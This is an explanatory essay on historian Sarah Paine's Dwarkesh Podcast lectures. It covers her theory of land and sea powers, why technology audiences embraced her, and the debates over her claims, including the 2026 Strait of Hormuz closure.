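# How technologists and AI-policy audiences received Sarah Paine's lectures

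## Sarah Paine, her lectures and her theory of land and sea powers

Sarah C. M. Paine (born 1957) is an American historian of war and diplomacy in Russia, China and Japan. She taught strategy at the U.S. Naval War College, a graduate school for military officers in Newport, Rhode Island, from 2000 until she retired in 2025. Since 2023 she has appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast, a show known for long interviews about artificial intelligence, and people who work in technology have listened to her lectures there. In most of the lectures, she builds on the idea that states that can defend themselves at sea will develop different armies, economies and governments from states that have to defend a land border, and will want different things from their neighbours.

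### Career and books

Paine trained as a historian of Russia and China at Columbia University, where she finished her doctorate in 1993, and came to the study of sea power later. She spent years in foreign archives. Salve Regina University's *Geopolitics and Lessons from the Last Cold War*, the page for a seminar she taught, lists ten years of research in Australia, China, Japan, Russia, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. She thinks anyone who studies another society should be able to read its language. She is modest about her own languages, and told Dwarkesh Patel in *Why dictators keep making the same fatal mistake* (2023) that it had taken her years to "bungle my way through them".

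Her first book, *Imperial Rivals* (1996), covers the disputed frontier between China and Russia from 1858 to 1924. *The Sino-Japanese War of 1894–1895* (2003) and *The Wars for Asia, 1911–1949* (2012) cover the conflicts that remade East Asia. *The Japanese Empire* (2017) traces Japan's grand strategy from the Meiji Restoration of 1868 to the Pacific War. Paine uses "grand strategy" to mean coordinating all of a state's instruments of power (military, economic and diplomatic) to pursue its main goals. She is working on a history of the Cold War.

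Paine learned the maritime half of her theory at the Naval War College. She told Patel that she had spent her early career studying two of the greatest continental empires in history without realising that they were both continental powers. Then she had to teach British and American maritime strategy, about which she knew next to nothing. She attended her colleagues' lectures in a team-taught strategy course and edited several naval books with her husband, the historian Bruce Elleman, partly to learn the subject. She calls the contrast between land and sea powers her biggest career takeaway. *Centuries of Security* (2022), an article of about twenty pages in the *Journal of Military History*, is her scholarly account of it.

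### The podcast and the episodes

Patel studied computer science and interviews people at length after heavy preparation. His guests include the heads of AI companies, among them Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, but also historians such as Stephen Kotkin and Robert Caro. The audio feed of the Dwarkesh Podcast has eight episodes with Paine:

- 4 October 2023: the interview with Patel already mentioned, nearly two and a half hours long.
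- 16 January 2025: *The war for India*, on Soviet, Chinese and American meddling in India and Pakistan.
- 23 January 2025: *Why Japan lost WWII*, on the ideas, economics and military culture of the Japanese empire.
- 30 January 2025: *How Mao conquered China*, on a gifted wartime commander who proved a disaster in peacetime.
- 25 July 2025: *How Imperial Japan defeated Tsarist Russia & Qing China*, on how a country of 47 million beat neighbours of 130 million and 400 million.
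- 5 September 2025: *How Hitler almost starved Britain*, on the Battle of the Atlantic and Britain's way of fighting Germany.
- 31 October 2025: *How Russia sabotaged China's rise*, on the two countries' relations from the tsars to the present.
- 19 December 2025: *Why Russia Lost the Cold War*, a tour of the competing explanations for the Soviet collapse.

Podcast Digest's *Why Putin and Xi can't escape geography* summarises a ninth appearance, a lecture of the same title with no questions afterwards. Podcast Digest gives no date for the lecture, and the audio feed does not include it. It may come from the live series of July 2025. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sitemap* (2025) lists six parts in that series, but only four are in the feed. Patel billed the December 2025 lecture as the last of the series, and the feed has no newer episode with Paine up to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The avalanche that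 hit math is coming for AI development* of 13 November 2026.

The 2023 episode is an ordinary interview, and the lecture format came a year later. In *Sarah Paine & Dwarkesh Patel Lecture Series*, Patel called Paine "my most popular guest to date" and invited the public to three evenings in San Francisco in October and November 2024, each with an hour's lecture and 90 minutes of discussion. Those evenings became the January 2025 episodes. In the one on India, Paine announces her "game plan" at the start and works through maps for just over an hour. Patel then questions her for another 70 minutes, on topics as far from India as Bismarck and the training of American officers. By October 2025, the questions had shrunk to about 25 minutes, after a 65-minute lecture.

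### The theory

In *The Strategic Significance of the South China Sea*, a talk at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Paine (2018) began her argument with how easily a country can be invaded. A few countries have enough water around them to sink an invading army before it lands. Paine calls them maritime powers, and her standard examples are Britain and the United States. Nearly all other countries have neighbours who can march in. Russia and China are her standard examples of continental powers. She says people at the Naval War College call maritime powers whales and continental powers elephants.

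In Paine's theory, a land power does not become a sea power by buying ships. China has built a large navy, but in *By Land or by Sea*, Paine (2025) points out that its ships must leave port through narrow, shallow seas full of islands, and that China's neighbours could close those waters in wartime with submarines, drones and shore artillery. Germany had the same problem in both world wars, when Britain blocked its way out of the North Sea. Paine also draws on Alfred Thayer Mahan, a naval officer who taught at the War College in the late nineteenth century and listed what a full maritime power needs. It must have a moat, good internal transport, reliable access to the open ocean, a dense coastal population, a people engaged in commerce, and stable government. In her reading, China does not meet all of these requirements.

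A continental power needs a large army at all times to defend its land borders against neighbours and to garrison conquered territory. But Paine argues that the army's main job is to keep the regime in power. She compares China's People's Liberation Army to the Praetorian Guard, the household troops of the Roman emperors. Such armies are expensive and sometimes stage coups. A navy is also expensive, but it guards merchant ships as well as the coast, and their trade brings in the money to pay for it.

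Paine argues that continental rulers organise production around military needs and tighten authoritarian rule so that those needs come before civilian ones. They then need a big enemy to justify the repression, and creating one leads to more wars. A state protected by the sea can leave more of its wealth in commerce and industry. Commerce depends on predictable rules, and Paine thinks it is no coincidence that Hugo Grotius, whom she calls the founding father of international law, came from the Dutch Republic, a trading empire.

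These differences carry over into foreign policy. A continental power seeks safety by taking land. Paine gives it two rules, which are to avoid wars on two fronts and to allow no great power next door. To follow them, it takes on neighbours one at a time, destabilises the rising ones, absorbs the failing ones, and keeps weak countries as buffers against strong ones. Her India lecture gives an example. When Mao sent an army into Tibet in 1950 and built roads across it, Paine explains, the buffer between China and India shrank to a few small Himalayan kingdoms. India had been generous to the new Chinese government and had even recognised its sovereignty over Tibet. In 1962 China went to war with India and took the Aksai Chin plateau, which carried China's best road into Tibet. China got the land it wanted but made India permanently hostile, and within ten years India had doubled its army and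 raised ten mountain divisions. A power that does this along every border ends up with unstable or hostile neighbours and no lasting allies. The strategy also has no stopping point, which is how Paine explains the repeated collapses in Russian and Chinese history.

Paine calls war over territory a negative-sum game because it leaves the two sides poorer overall. Suppose a province is worth 100 to whoever holds it, and the war over it destroys 40. The loser is down 100 and the winner gains only 60, so together they have lost 40, not counting the dead. Paine's own examples are Syria and eastern Ukraine, where the fighting ruined the territory being fought over. Trade is positive-sum because both sides normally gain, and they can keep trading year after year. A maritime power therefore sees foreign countries as markets, and it wants seas open to everyone and common rules for doing business.

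In Paine's account, conquest was once profitable. When land produced both the goods a state could sell and the peasants it could conscript, the continental strategy worked well enough to build the great empires of Eurasia. Paine dates the change to the Industrial Revolution, which made sustained economic growth possible. Wars interrupt that growth, which otherwise compounds. The cost of moving goods by sea later collapsed. Malcolm McLean, the owner of an American trucking company, put his trucks' cargo boxes onto ships and cut the cost of loading from $5.86 a ton to 16 cents. Podcast Digest reports from the geography lecture that the biggest container ships now carry more than 21,000 boxes, compared with perhaps 600 on the longest train. Paine is dismissive of China's plan to revive the overland Silk Road.

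Most countries don't have a sea to shield them from their neighbors, but they can still join what Paine calls the maritime order, the rules-based order of treaties, laws and institutions, mostly built after 1945, under which states trade and settle disputes. Members gain allies with an interest in upholding the rules that protect them all, and so get some of the security that Britain got from the Channel. In her work, "continental" therefore describes both a country's geography and an outlook that its government can adopt or drop. Japan, for example, is an island nation that lives by trade, yet in the 1930s it seized an empire on the Asian mainland and ruined itself. The United States spent most of the nineteenth century expanding by land, through war and purchase, before it began to think like a maritime power.

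### Britain against Napoleon

Paine applies the theory to the wars between Britain and Napoleonic France in both the 2018 talk and the 2025 essay. France had a good Atlantic coast but also land neighbours, so it needed a huge army. Its neighbours needed huge armies too, and the continental states spent two decades ruining one another. Britain did without a large standing army. Its navy kept invaders away and shipping lanes open, and commerce paid for the navy.

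A navy could not capture Paris, however. Paine says the British learned through much trial and error how a sea power can fight a land power or, in her terms, how a whale hunts an elephant. They kept their own economy growing and cut off France's trade by blockade and raids on its shipping. They would "rent an elephant" by paying and arming the continental states that France threatened most. They avoided the enemy's main army at the outset and fought in a peripheral theatre that was easier to reach by sea than by land, where France would lose more than they did.

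After the Royal Navy won at Trafalgar in 1805, Napoleon tried to close the whole continent to British goods. The embargo hurt France and its allies more than Britain, because only Britain had other markets. Russia kept trading with Britain, so Napoleon invaded Russia, with ruinous results. Meanwhile, British money helped keep Austrian, Prussian and Russian armies in the field, and a British campaign in Spain and Portugal drained French strength. It took seven coalitions to defeat him for good. Paine writes that virtually every country in Europe suffered extensive war damage, while the British economy came through unscathed.

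As an island, Britain could decide whether, when and where to join a war. France could be invaded by land, and a country with an enemy army coming over its border has to surrender or fight on a day the enemy has picked. Paine thinks Britain threw this advantage away in 1914, when it sent a mass army to the main front and kept it there, and she puts British army deaths in that war at twice those of the Second World War. The sea also doesn't protect an island by itself. After the fall of France in 1940, German submarines operated from French ports and sank so much merchant shipping that Britain came close to losing the supplies it needed to survive. Convoys, codebreaking, radar and air cover reversed Germany's advantage, and Paine recounts that Germany lost 41 submarines in May 1943 and pulled the rest out of the North Atlantic.

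### "By Land or by Sea"

Paine's essay in the September/October 2025 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, the American foreign-policy journal, applies her theory to the present. She traces the rivalry between the United States and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to the older disagreement over whether power comes from territory or from trade, while other analysts explain it by ideology, military balances or the choices of particular leaders. Russia is clearly a continental power in her terms. China is harder to classify because it grew rich inside the maritime order and has not launched an outright war of conquest as Russia has. *Foreign Affairs*, introducing an interview with her, calls China continental "in most but not all ways". Paine classifies it as continental because of its territorial claims against neighbours from Japan to Bhutan, its threat to take Taiwan by force, and lesser pressures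 that include cyberattacks and limits on exports of rare-earth minerals.

She advises Washington to win this second cold war as it won the first, slowly and by staying richer. In her view, that means staying out of hot wars in places it cannot reach by sea, using sanctions to shut aggressors out of the maritime economy, adding allies, and arming Ukraine for as long as the war lasts. Washington should also welcome any continental power that gives up its designs on other people's land.

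The last part of the essay is about the United States. In the 2023 interview, Paine told Patel that Americans could choose their wars "unless we start doing terrible things to the Mexicans and the Canadians". Two years later, she writes that Washington is picking fights with both. It has put tariffs on its trading partners, berated friendly democracies and paralysed the institutions that set the rules of trade, and its officials have mused about absorbing Canada, seizing Greenland and retaking the Panama Canal. Paine sees this as continental behaviour by a country that two oceans protect, and she likens "America First" to Napoleon's slogan for his embargo, *la France avant tout* (France before everything). Former partners could respond by forming alliances that exclude the United States. In her worst case, it becomes the shared main enemy of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with no friends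 left to help. Even alone, China would be an opponent with far more people and a much larger manufacturing base.

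## Why the lectures became popular with a technology audience

In a progress update on the Dwarkesh Podcast from the summer of 2024, Patel says he had been reading about the Second World War for months before he thought of recording an episode on it. He then asked on Twitter whom he should interview, and Tanner Greer, an essayist who writes about strategy and China, gave Paine what Patel calls a "rave review". Patel describes her as "an obscure intellectual and a hidden gem", and as his most popular guest. At that point she had given only the 2023 interview, so the lecture format can't explain her initial popularity.

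In *Sarah Paine & Dwarkesh Patel Lecture Series* (2024), Patel wrote that his interview with Paine had convinced him she knew far more than one episode could cover, and that she then offered to turn her decades of archival research into a lecture series. Substack, the newsletter company that hosts Patel's site, paid for the tickets and streamed the lectures in its app. The lectures were held at The Lab, an arts space in San Francisco, and Patel's paying subscribers could book 48 hours before anyone else.

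Patel wrote in the notes to *How Imperial Japan defeated Tsarist Russia & Qing China* (2025) that he still had "so many questions" when the series ended, and he invited Paine back at once. In his June 2025 notice of the new series on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called her "my most popular guest, 4 times over", referring to the four Paine episodes he had released by then.

### Rankings and view counts

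Patel, in *AMA*, gave the fullest account of where she stands among his guests. The title is short for "ask me anything", and in the episode, from 2025, two friends who do research at Anthropic, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, put listeners' questions to him. Paine came first, "by far". David Reich, a geneticist who studies ancient DNA, came second, and after him Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Then came Douglas and Bricken themselves, or Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who writes about the race to build advanced AI. The heads of the AI labs were lower still. Patel joked that if one counts the minutes people watch, "I host the Sarah Payne Podcast where I occasionally talk about AI". (The transcript misspells her name throughout, and has him saying "I have electric chairs with her" where he must have said "a lecture series".)

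He gave this ranking off the top of his head, adding "or something" to the lower places, and cited no numbers. But the order agrees with what he wrote in 2024, when he said his analytics showed that the audience cared "very little" how famous a guest was, and that the episodes with Bricken, Douglas and Aschenbrenner had outperformed some with the chief executives of famous companies.

Publicly available figures are less complete. The October 2025 lecture on Russia and China had 1.5 million views by June 2026. LunarCrush, a service that tracks social media activity, put Patel's YouTube channel at 1.2 million followers in February 2026 and reported 905,600 "engagements" with a short clip of Paine from August 2025. Engagements are not views, and someone who reacts to a short clip may never open a two-hour lecture. These numbers don't show which of her lectures did best, but they suggest that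 the Russia and China lecture reached many people who don't follow the channel, even if some viewers watched it twice.

### An unknown expert

The most developed explanation for her success comes from a 2025 online comment responding to Patel's joke. The commenter is apparently Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist whom Patel interviewed in 2024. There is little doubt about this, because someone who replied congratulated Patel on having had the commenter on the show and asked about an essay on Gwern's website.

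The comment borrows two terms from investing. "Alpha" is the extra return an investor earns by spotting something the market has missed, and "beta" is the return from holding what everyone else holds. For an interviewer, alpha means finding a person or topic that others have neglected. That search is most of the work, and obvious questions are enough afterward. Beta means interviewing the usual people about the usual topics, but with more preparation and harder questions. Famous guests are difficult because they have already said most of what they are willing to say and have learned to stick to their message. Paine had spent decades in archives and had rarely appeared on camera, so nearly anything she said was new to Patel's listeners.

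Patel's ranking supports about half of this. The top two places belong to scholars whom few of his listeners had probably heard interviewed before. But the next two belong to Nadella and Zuckerberg, who are heavily overexposed and still rank above the AI researchers, so fame seems to count for something. Being unknown is also not enough on its own. Patel has interviewed many specialists without a public following, and he says it is very hard to predict which of them will become popular. In the 2024 update he worried that an obscure scholar might become "the next Sally Paine, or wilt under the camera". Another commenter objected that Gwern had underrated distribution, because a guest who has appeared on many other podcasts is still worth booking if a host's own audience hasn't heard them.

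In the comment, Gwern also compared a good interviewer to a foraging animal that strips a patch of food and then has to leave it to recover. Gwern thought Paine's patch was bare and predicted that she would probably have more to say in about five years, and that she probably wouldn't be the most popular guest ever for another successful podcaster who booked her. Patel brought her back within months, and the lecture that later passed a million views came from that second visit. Paine evidently had more left to say than Gwern thought. Each new lecture covered a different war or pair of countries, and she had written whole books about several of them.

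### A framework that listeners can reuse

Noah Smith, an economics blogger and a friend of Patel's, came across Paine in a video interview with Patel. In Noahpinion's *Sarah C. Paine*, he writes that he was "immediately struck" that she could fit both current events and twentieth-century history into "a single cohesive framework" and explain it in simple language. He then interviewed her at length by email and started reading *The Wars for Asia*.

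The framework Smith means is the contrast between land and sea powers. It understandably appeals to people who never studied history, because a listener who grasps this one distinction can apply it to a case Paine hasn't mentioned and get some kind of answer, though not necessarily a correct one. Few history lectures let listeners do this. Engineers may also like simple theories, but this is a guess, and Smith, an economist, doesn't say it.

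At least one enthusiast in the San Francisco audience seems to have taken away a method of argument rather than ideas about the sea. A blogger who writes about technology attended the lecture on the end of the Cold War and took notes by hand in the dark because phones weren't allowed. Five weeks later, a user called ashia (2025) posted an essay from the same blog, *The life-changing Sarah Paine framework*, on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Judging by the discussion, the framework is the way the Naval War College requires its students to build an argument in their papers. They state a thesis, set out the best counter-argument, then answer it from a perspective other than the one they started with. One commenter pointed out that philosophers have long done something similar and call it dialectic.

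valstechblog (2025), in *Lecture Notes*, shows the method at work. Paine opened with the thesis that Ronald Reagan won the Cold War. She then gave the rival explanations that look to pressure from outside, such as the arms race with the United States and China, and those that look inside the Soviet bloc, to bad incentives, false production reports and revolts in Eastern Europe. After that she combined the two. A listener could disagree with every claim about land powers and still find this useful.

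### Her manner, and the mood of the time

Much of the praise for the lectures is about Paine as a speaker. valstechblog called the Cold War evening "objectively one of the best lectures I've ever seen on any topic", admired the shorthand on her slides and found her "disarmingly funny". A Hacker News commenter called her "quick witted and insightful". A listener to the 2023 interview liked how she reframed Patel's questions and called the interview their favourite episode of any podcast.

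The discussions also gave her room to illustrate her explanations of Soviet economic planning with her own experiences. She told the San Francisco audience about living in the Soviet Union in the 1980s, when everyone wanted a video recorder to watch Western films and she went to great lengths to buy one for her host family with foreign currency. Russians in a supermarket laughed at her because she couldn't find the sour cream, which the staff ladled into glass jars. The potatoes were so soft that she had to carve away the bad parts, but the beets were fine, so she learned to make very good borscht.

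Some of her appeal may lie in her readiness to say she doesn't know, though there is little evidence that listeners find this refreshing. When Smith asked whether there was evidence that sea powers have fewer coups, she answered, "I do not have data." Asked how much the American invasion of Iraq had damaged the rules-based order, she said, "Who knows." None of the dozen people in the Hacker News thread mentions this readiness, although one praises her for reading everything she can find before she forms an opinion. She is not a cautious speaker in general. In the same exchange with Smith, she said flatly, "There is no non-military solution to Russia," and named the countries Russia would attack after Ukraine.

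Anxiety about Russia and China may have created an audience for lectures like Paine's, though it may not explain why she in particular became popular. Smith introduced her to his readers by saying that a new cold war had begun, that a hot one was possible, and that people needed analysts who understood how the last cold war was won. Patel first interviewed her twenty months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and they talked about Xi and Putin as well as Hitler. But other guests discussed the same concerns. In September 2024 the Dwarkesh Podcast released an interview with Daniel Yergin, a far better-known historian, titled *Oil destroyed Hitler, fracking destroyed Putin*. Yergin was not among the names that came to mind when Patel ranked his guests.

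Patel's preparation surely helped too. Commenters on Hacker News admired it, and one wrote that he reads everything by a guest beforehand and has an "uncannily casual familiarity" with their arguments. But he spends a week or two preparing for every guest, so this doesn't explain why Paine's lectures in particular became popular. Her delivery and the reusable structure of her talks are more likely explanations, because they are particular to her and listeners bring them up unprompted.

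### How much of the audience works in technology

Some of the lectures' popularity with technologists certainly came from their host and setting. The live lectures took place in San Francisco, where Patel was best known for talking to AI researchers. valstechblog heard about the Cold War lecture from friends, and listed an "increasing need for well-informed and tech-forward policy" among the evening's lessons. Smith, too, was a friend of Patel's before he came to admire Paine. On Hacker News, one commenter recommended the podcast to anyone interested in AI, while noting that Paine's lectures are "completely unrelated". Another wrote that Patel seemed to cover all his personal interests, and listed ancient genetics, history and, "ofc", AI. For these two commenters, interest in the lectures seems to have followed from an interest in AI.

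Companies that sell data for training AI models have sponsored her episodes, which also suggests that she has a technology audience. These companies have few possible customers, nearly all of them in the AI industry, and would hardly pay to reach people who like naval history unless they thought some of those customers were listening. Patel wrote in 2024 that sponsors came to him because he had "a great audience with lots of potential users". However, such a sponsor can do well with only a handful of the right listeners, so the sponsorships are evidence that the technology audience is valuable and little evidence of its size.

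The live events have a similar weakness as evidence. If an AI-focused podcast gives its paying subscribers the first chance at seats in San Francisco, many attendees will work in technology no matter who is speaking. The live audience was also tiny compared with the audience for the recordings.

YouTube's public view counts don't show viewers' occupations, but Patel's ranking allows a rough inference. The more Paine outdraws his AI guests, the smaller the share of her viewers who could also have watched them. Suppose an interview with the head of an AI lab draws 400,000 viewers (a number invented for this example) and a Paine lecture draws 1.5 million. Even if all 400,000 also watched Paine, they would make up little more than a quarter of her audience. The other 1.1 million would have skipped the AI interview. Some of them might work in technology and be tired of hearing about AI, but it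 is more likely that most came for the history. One listener to the 2023 interview had studied military history in graduate school and wished she had been able to take Paine's classes.

The lectures are popular with a technology audience, but that audience is a well-connected minority of the people who watch Paine. Their popularity there is even weaker evidence of interest among the AI-policy audience, which is a much smaller group. Nobody has shown how many of its members watched.

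In October 2026 Paine moved further from that minority when she appeared on *The Diary of a CEO*, the interview show of the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett. Bartlett's channel has several times as many subscribers as Patel's, and his guests talk about health, money and relationships as often as technology. A large view count there would show that the general public likes Paine, but it would reveal almost nothing about the views of people who build AI or write rules for it. The interview does test Gwern's prediction, since Bartlett is the sort of successful podcaster Gwern had in mind. Bartlett has hosted far more celebrities than Patel, so Paine would have to do extraordinarily well to come first there too.

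## What historians and commentators praised and disputed

Historians have reviewed Paine's books for more than twenty years and have mostly admired them. They seem to have published very little about her lectures or her *Foreign Affairs* essay. Academic journals review books, not podcasts, so the scarcity of published responses doesn't mean that historians agree with her. The public arguments over her theory have come mostly from economists, bloggers and anonymous listeners.

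### The reviews of her books

*The Sino-Japanese War of 1894–1895* was one of the few English-language books on the war, and reviewers welcomed it. Theodore Cook, in the *Journal of Military History*, thought it filled a gap that historians of East Asia had long complained about. David Wright, in the *International History Review*, liked Paine's attention to "face", the Chinese concern with public standing, which earlier writers on the war had neglected. Katherine Reist, in *China Review International*, praised the research and the argument but noted a small mistake. Paine dates the Guangxu Emperor's death to the day after the Empress Dowager Cixi's, while most accounts put it the day before.

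In *The Wars for Asia, 1911–1949*, Paine argues that China's civil war, Japan's war in China and the Pacific War were nested wars that historians should study as a single long conflict. Diana Lary, a historian of wartime China, called this reinterpretation "original, perceptive, and long-overdue" in an endorsement reproduced on World of Books' page for the book. Herbert Bix, Emperor Hirohito's biographer, recommended Paine's framework to students of comparative history in a comment reproduced on the bookseller Abbey's page.

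Tosh Minohara of Kobe University had a more mixed view. He admired Paine's work in archives in several languages, but pointed out that left-wing historians in Japan had long written of a "fifteen-year war". He also worried about hindsight, because Japan's diplomats and civilian leaders in the 1930s did not see themselves as following one path to war with America. He thought Paine knew China much better than Japan, and that she treated the Japanese army and navy as if each were united, when factions inside them were fighting over policy.

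Cambridge University Press (2017) prints praise from several specialists for *The Japanese Empire*. Louis Perez wrote that the book should be "required reading for any scholar of modern Japanese history". Tak Matsusaka, who wrote a history of Japanese Manchuria, found Paine's reading of Japan as a cautionary tale "compelling", though the publisher quotes him from the middle of a sentence. Publishers choose such quotes to sell books, so the quotes are poor evidence of what the reviewers disliked.

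The reviewers' reservations about this book matter more for the lectures because they concern the contrast between land and sea powers. Paine argues that Japan did well while it fought like a sea power and ruined itself when it turned to conquest on the mainland. Japanese scholars had made that point since the 1960s, and few dispute it. She also argues that continental powers tend by nature towards conflict and maritime powers towards peace. Michael Green, who studies Japanese strategy, and the historian W. Puck Brecher found this claim too simple compared with the rest of the book. David Stoffey, in the foreign-policy magazine *Charged Affairs*, offered the Congress of Vienna as a counterexample. Austria, Prussia and Russia, all continental powers, joined Britain in the 1815 settlement, and the great powers then avoided war with one another for nearly forty years.

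Paine's lectures depend on her general claim about land and sea powers, which she uses to connect one country's history to the next. Readers of *The Japanese Empire* can skip that claim and lose little. The reviewers vouch for her research on the wars of East Asia, but their reviews are much weaker support for what she says about the Battle of the Atlantic or about what China will do next.

### Does geography shape governments?

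Noah Smith called Paine's arguments "extremely persuasive", but in the Noahpinion interview he questioned her claim that a state protected by water can do without a large army in its capital and so leans towards trade and democracy. He named maritime states that had fallen to soldiers or plotters: Japan in the 1930s, England under Oliver Cromwell, Indonesia under Suharto, and Athens in 411 BC, when oligarchs overthrew the democracy. He asked whether data showed that maritime powers are less prone to authoritarianism.

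Paine had no data on coups. She guessed that they are more likely where a large army has a big presence in the capital and legal institutions are weak. She added that countries that follow the rules have fewer coups, but this is nearly true by definition, since a coup breaks the rules.

In Paine's theory, exposed land borders lead to big armies, and big armies lead to authoritarian rule. Her guess about coups keeps the link between armies and authoritarianism but leaves out the borders. Cromwell's army existed because Parliament had fought a civil war against the king. Suharto's grew out of a war of independence and the suppression of revolts across a country of islands. Both cases fit the idea that armies are dangerous to governments, but neither army existed mainly to guard a land border.

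Athens is the most awkward of the four cases for Paine, because she had just used it as one of her two models. She told Smith that its long walls had made it an island for military purposes, which let the Athenians concentrate on getting rich through trade. In her defence, she was describing Athens "at its height", and the coup came two years after the city had lost a huge expedition in Sicily.

Paine explains Japan as an island nation that adopted a continental outlook and behaved accordingly. But if a state counts as continental whenever it conquers its neighbours, then continental powers conquer their neighbours by definition, and no case could count against her theory. Four examples are also too few to settle the matter either way. A fair test would first sort countries by their borders, without looking at how their governments behaved, and then count the coups. It would also have to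 allow for wealth, since poor countries have far more coups than rich ones.

The idea that seas favour liberty is much older than Paine. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2023) found versions of it in Adam Smith and in David Hume, who thought that overseas merchants checked the power of the old nobility. The columnist thought the relationship was more nuanced than either of them supposed. For example, the Dutch Republic, which Paine treats as a model maritime state, depended on sea trade but also had a land border. A French army crossed that border in 1672 and occupied much of the country.

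Paine's concession means she can't claim that geography predicts how a country will be governed, at least until someone counts the cases. She can still make the looser claim that safety from invasion makes it easier to keep armies small and trade free, and she used the word "tendency" herself. The concession barely affects her policy advice. She wants Washington to welcome continental powers that give up conquest, which makes sense only if geography doesn't fix how a country behaves.

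Her next answer to Smith relied even less on geography. He asked why authoritarian continental powers were resurgent if the maritime order makes countries richer. Paine replied that what is good for a dictator differs from what is good for his people, and that Xi Jinping has been arresting successful entrepreneurs because he wants no rival base of power. This seems right to me as an account of dictators in general, but it would apply equally to a dictator who ruled an island.

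### Is sea power still decisive?

The Australian economist John Quiggin answered Smith's interview in *The end of maritime power* in February 2024. He agrees that the distinction between maritime and continental powers is crucial, but thinks the era of maritime dominance is over. He argues that ships have barely become faster since steam arrived, while aircraft, missiles and drones have improved enormously, and that a fleet can no longer hide from them in the open sea. His main evidence is the Black Sea, where Ukraine humiliated the Russian fleet even though Ukraine's own navy had lasted a day. He also thinks that air freight and telecommunications have made sea trade routes much less important. He predicted that if the conflict then under way in the Middle East continued, the economic effect of longer voyages would be "imperceptible" among all the other shocks.

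Quiggin's prediction held up fairly well in the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen was firing on ships at the time. *On Naval Power*, a Lawyers, Guns and Money blog post attacking a different article of Quiggin's, agreed with him on this point. It put the fall in Red Sea tonnage at some 65 per cent, but said that such attacks mostly divert trade and raise costs mildly. Ships could go round Africa, and sea transport is so cheap that a long detour rarely makes another route worthwhile. Bret Devereaux, a military historian, gives a rule of thumb in his ACOUP blog post *Collections* (2026) that shipping by sea costs about a third as much as by rail and a fifth as much as by truck.

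The Strait of Hormuz has no such detour, because it is the only way out of the Persian Gulf by sea. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran closed the strait within days. *Hormuz Shutdown Sends Global Shockwaves as UN Warns of Inflation Surge* (Schuler, 2026) cited figures from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, showing that traffic fell from an average of 129 ships a day in February to six in March.

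About a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade and a third of its seaborne fertiliser normally pass through the Strait of Hormuz. UNCTAD recorded an immediate rise in Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, to above $90 a barrel, along with surging tanker rates and war-risk insurance costs. Devereaux, writing in August, described oil prices nearly doubling, petrol rising by a third and diesel by half, a disruption that anyone buying diesel would have noticed. PortCalls' *Hormuz closure triggers global economic volatility, says UNCTAD* gives the agency's forecast that growth in world goods trade would slow from about 4.7 per cent in 2025 to between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent in 2026. This was only a forecast, and some of the slowdown may have had other causes.

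Quiggin wrongly treated all sea routes like the one through the Red Sea. He is right that expensive goods often go by air, but oil and fertiliser don't. His point about telecommunications is weaker than it looks, because international data travel mostly through seabed cables, which Paine had told Smith carry 99 per cent of digital traffic. During the crisis, according to Brookings' *A sinking feeling*, Iran threatened to charge a toll on data passing through cables under the strait.

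Quiggin's military argument held up much better during the war. Jackson (2026), in *The Price of Doubt*, wrote that American ships had a near-perfect record of shooting down Iranian missiles and drones, but that the strait was still closed after three months. Shipowners were presumably unwilling to accept the remaining risk. In March, *Ghost of Gallipoli* (2026), published in The Strategist, had already argued that no amount of American naval power could force a passage, although the United States had almost a fifth of its carrier fleet in the region. A ceasefire in April stopped the air strikes, but the Hoover Institution reported that fewer than ten ships a day were passing through afterwards.

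Navies still have their uses. The post on Lawyers, Guns and Money points out that Russia lost about a third of its Black Sea fleet and still closed Ukrainian ports and pushed grain exports onto costlier routes. That fleet was also old, badly maintained and stuck in a small sea, so its losses are a doubtful guide to how the US Navy would fare in the Pacific. China evidently expects warships to be useful, since it had built sixteen large amphibious assault vessels in eighteen years.

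Devereaux also argues from history that when no strong navy keeps the sea lanes open, pirates and states beside narrow straits tend to exploit them. Rome crippled the naval powers of the eastern Mediterranean in the second century BC without replacing them, and then spent decades fighting pirates. Pompey finally defeated them by attacking their bases on land. Devereaux thinks only the US Navy can now keep sea lanes open around the world, because doing so requires large carriers, landing forces and a network of foreign bases. China has sent ships to the Gulf of Aden since 2008, but typically only two warships and a supply ship for about six months at a time.

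Paine's argument depends on two claims, that sea trade makes countries rich and that a maritime power can protect it. Hormuz is strong evidence for the first and evidence against the second, at least in narrow waters beside a hostile coast. She allows for this in her own essay, where she argues that China's neighbours could shut its navy in with drones, submarines and shore artillery. Iran used similar methods against other countries' shipping. The advantage she attributes to maritime powers is therefore most secure on the open ocean, but many of the trade routes they depend on pass through straits bordered by other countries.

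### Who benefits from the rules

Quiggin also accuses maritime powers of writing rules that suit themselves and then treating them as "sacred principles". His example is the freedom of warships to sail where they like. He thinks trying to make China respect such rules will achieve nothing and could start a war by accident.

Devereaux values the system far more than Quiggin does, but he concedes most of the charge. The law of the sea forbids countries from closing a strait or attacking merchant ships without warning. It allows a blockade in wartime if the blockading country announces it, lists the banned goods and gives ships a chance to turn back. In practice only a state with a large ocean-going fleet can meet those conditions, so Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union outlawed the methods that weaker countries could use and kept their own. "We wrote the rules to favor us," Devereaux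 says. But he also thinks open seas benefit most people, and poor countries that import their food most of all.

Paine gave Smith a gentler account, in which the institutions of the rules-based order reflect "the contributions of all members" and no single power created them. This is hard to reconcile with Devereaux's history. Paine acknowledges that maritime empires seized places that produced valuable goods or lay on the way to them, but she thinks they eventually learned that following common rules was more profitable than holding down hostile populations. An anonymous Goodreads reader who otherwise admired *The Japanese Empire* thought this sort of account too kind to Britain, whose empire the reader called "rapacious". The reader is no authority, but people who lived under British rule had reason to doubt that trade came first and territory second.

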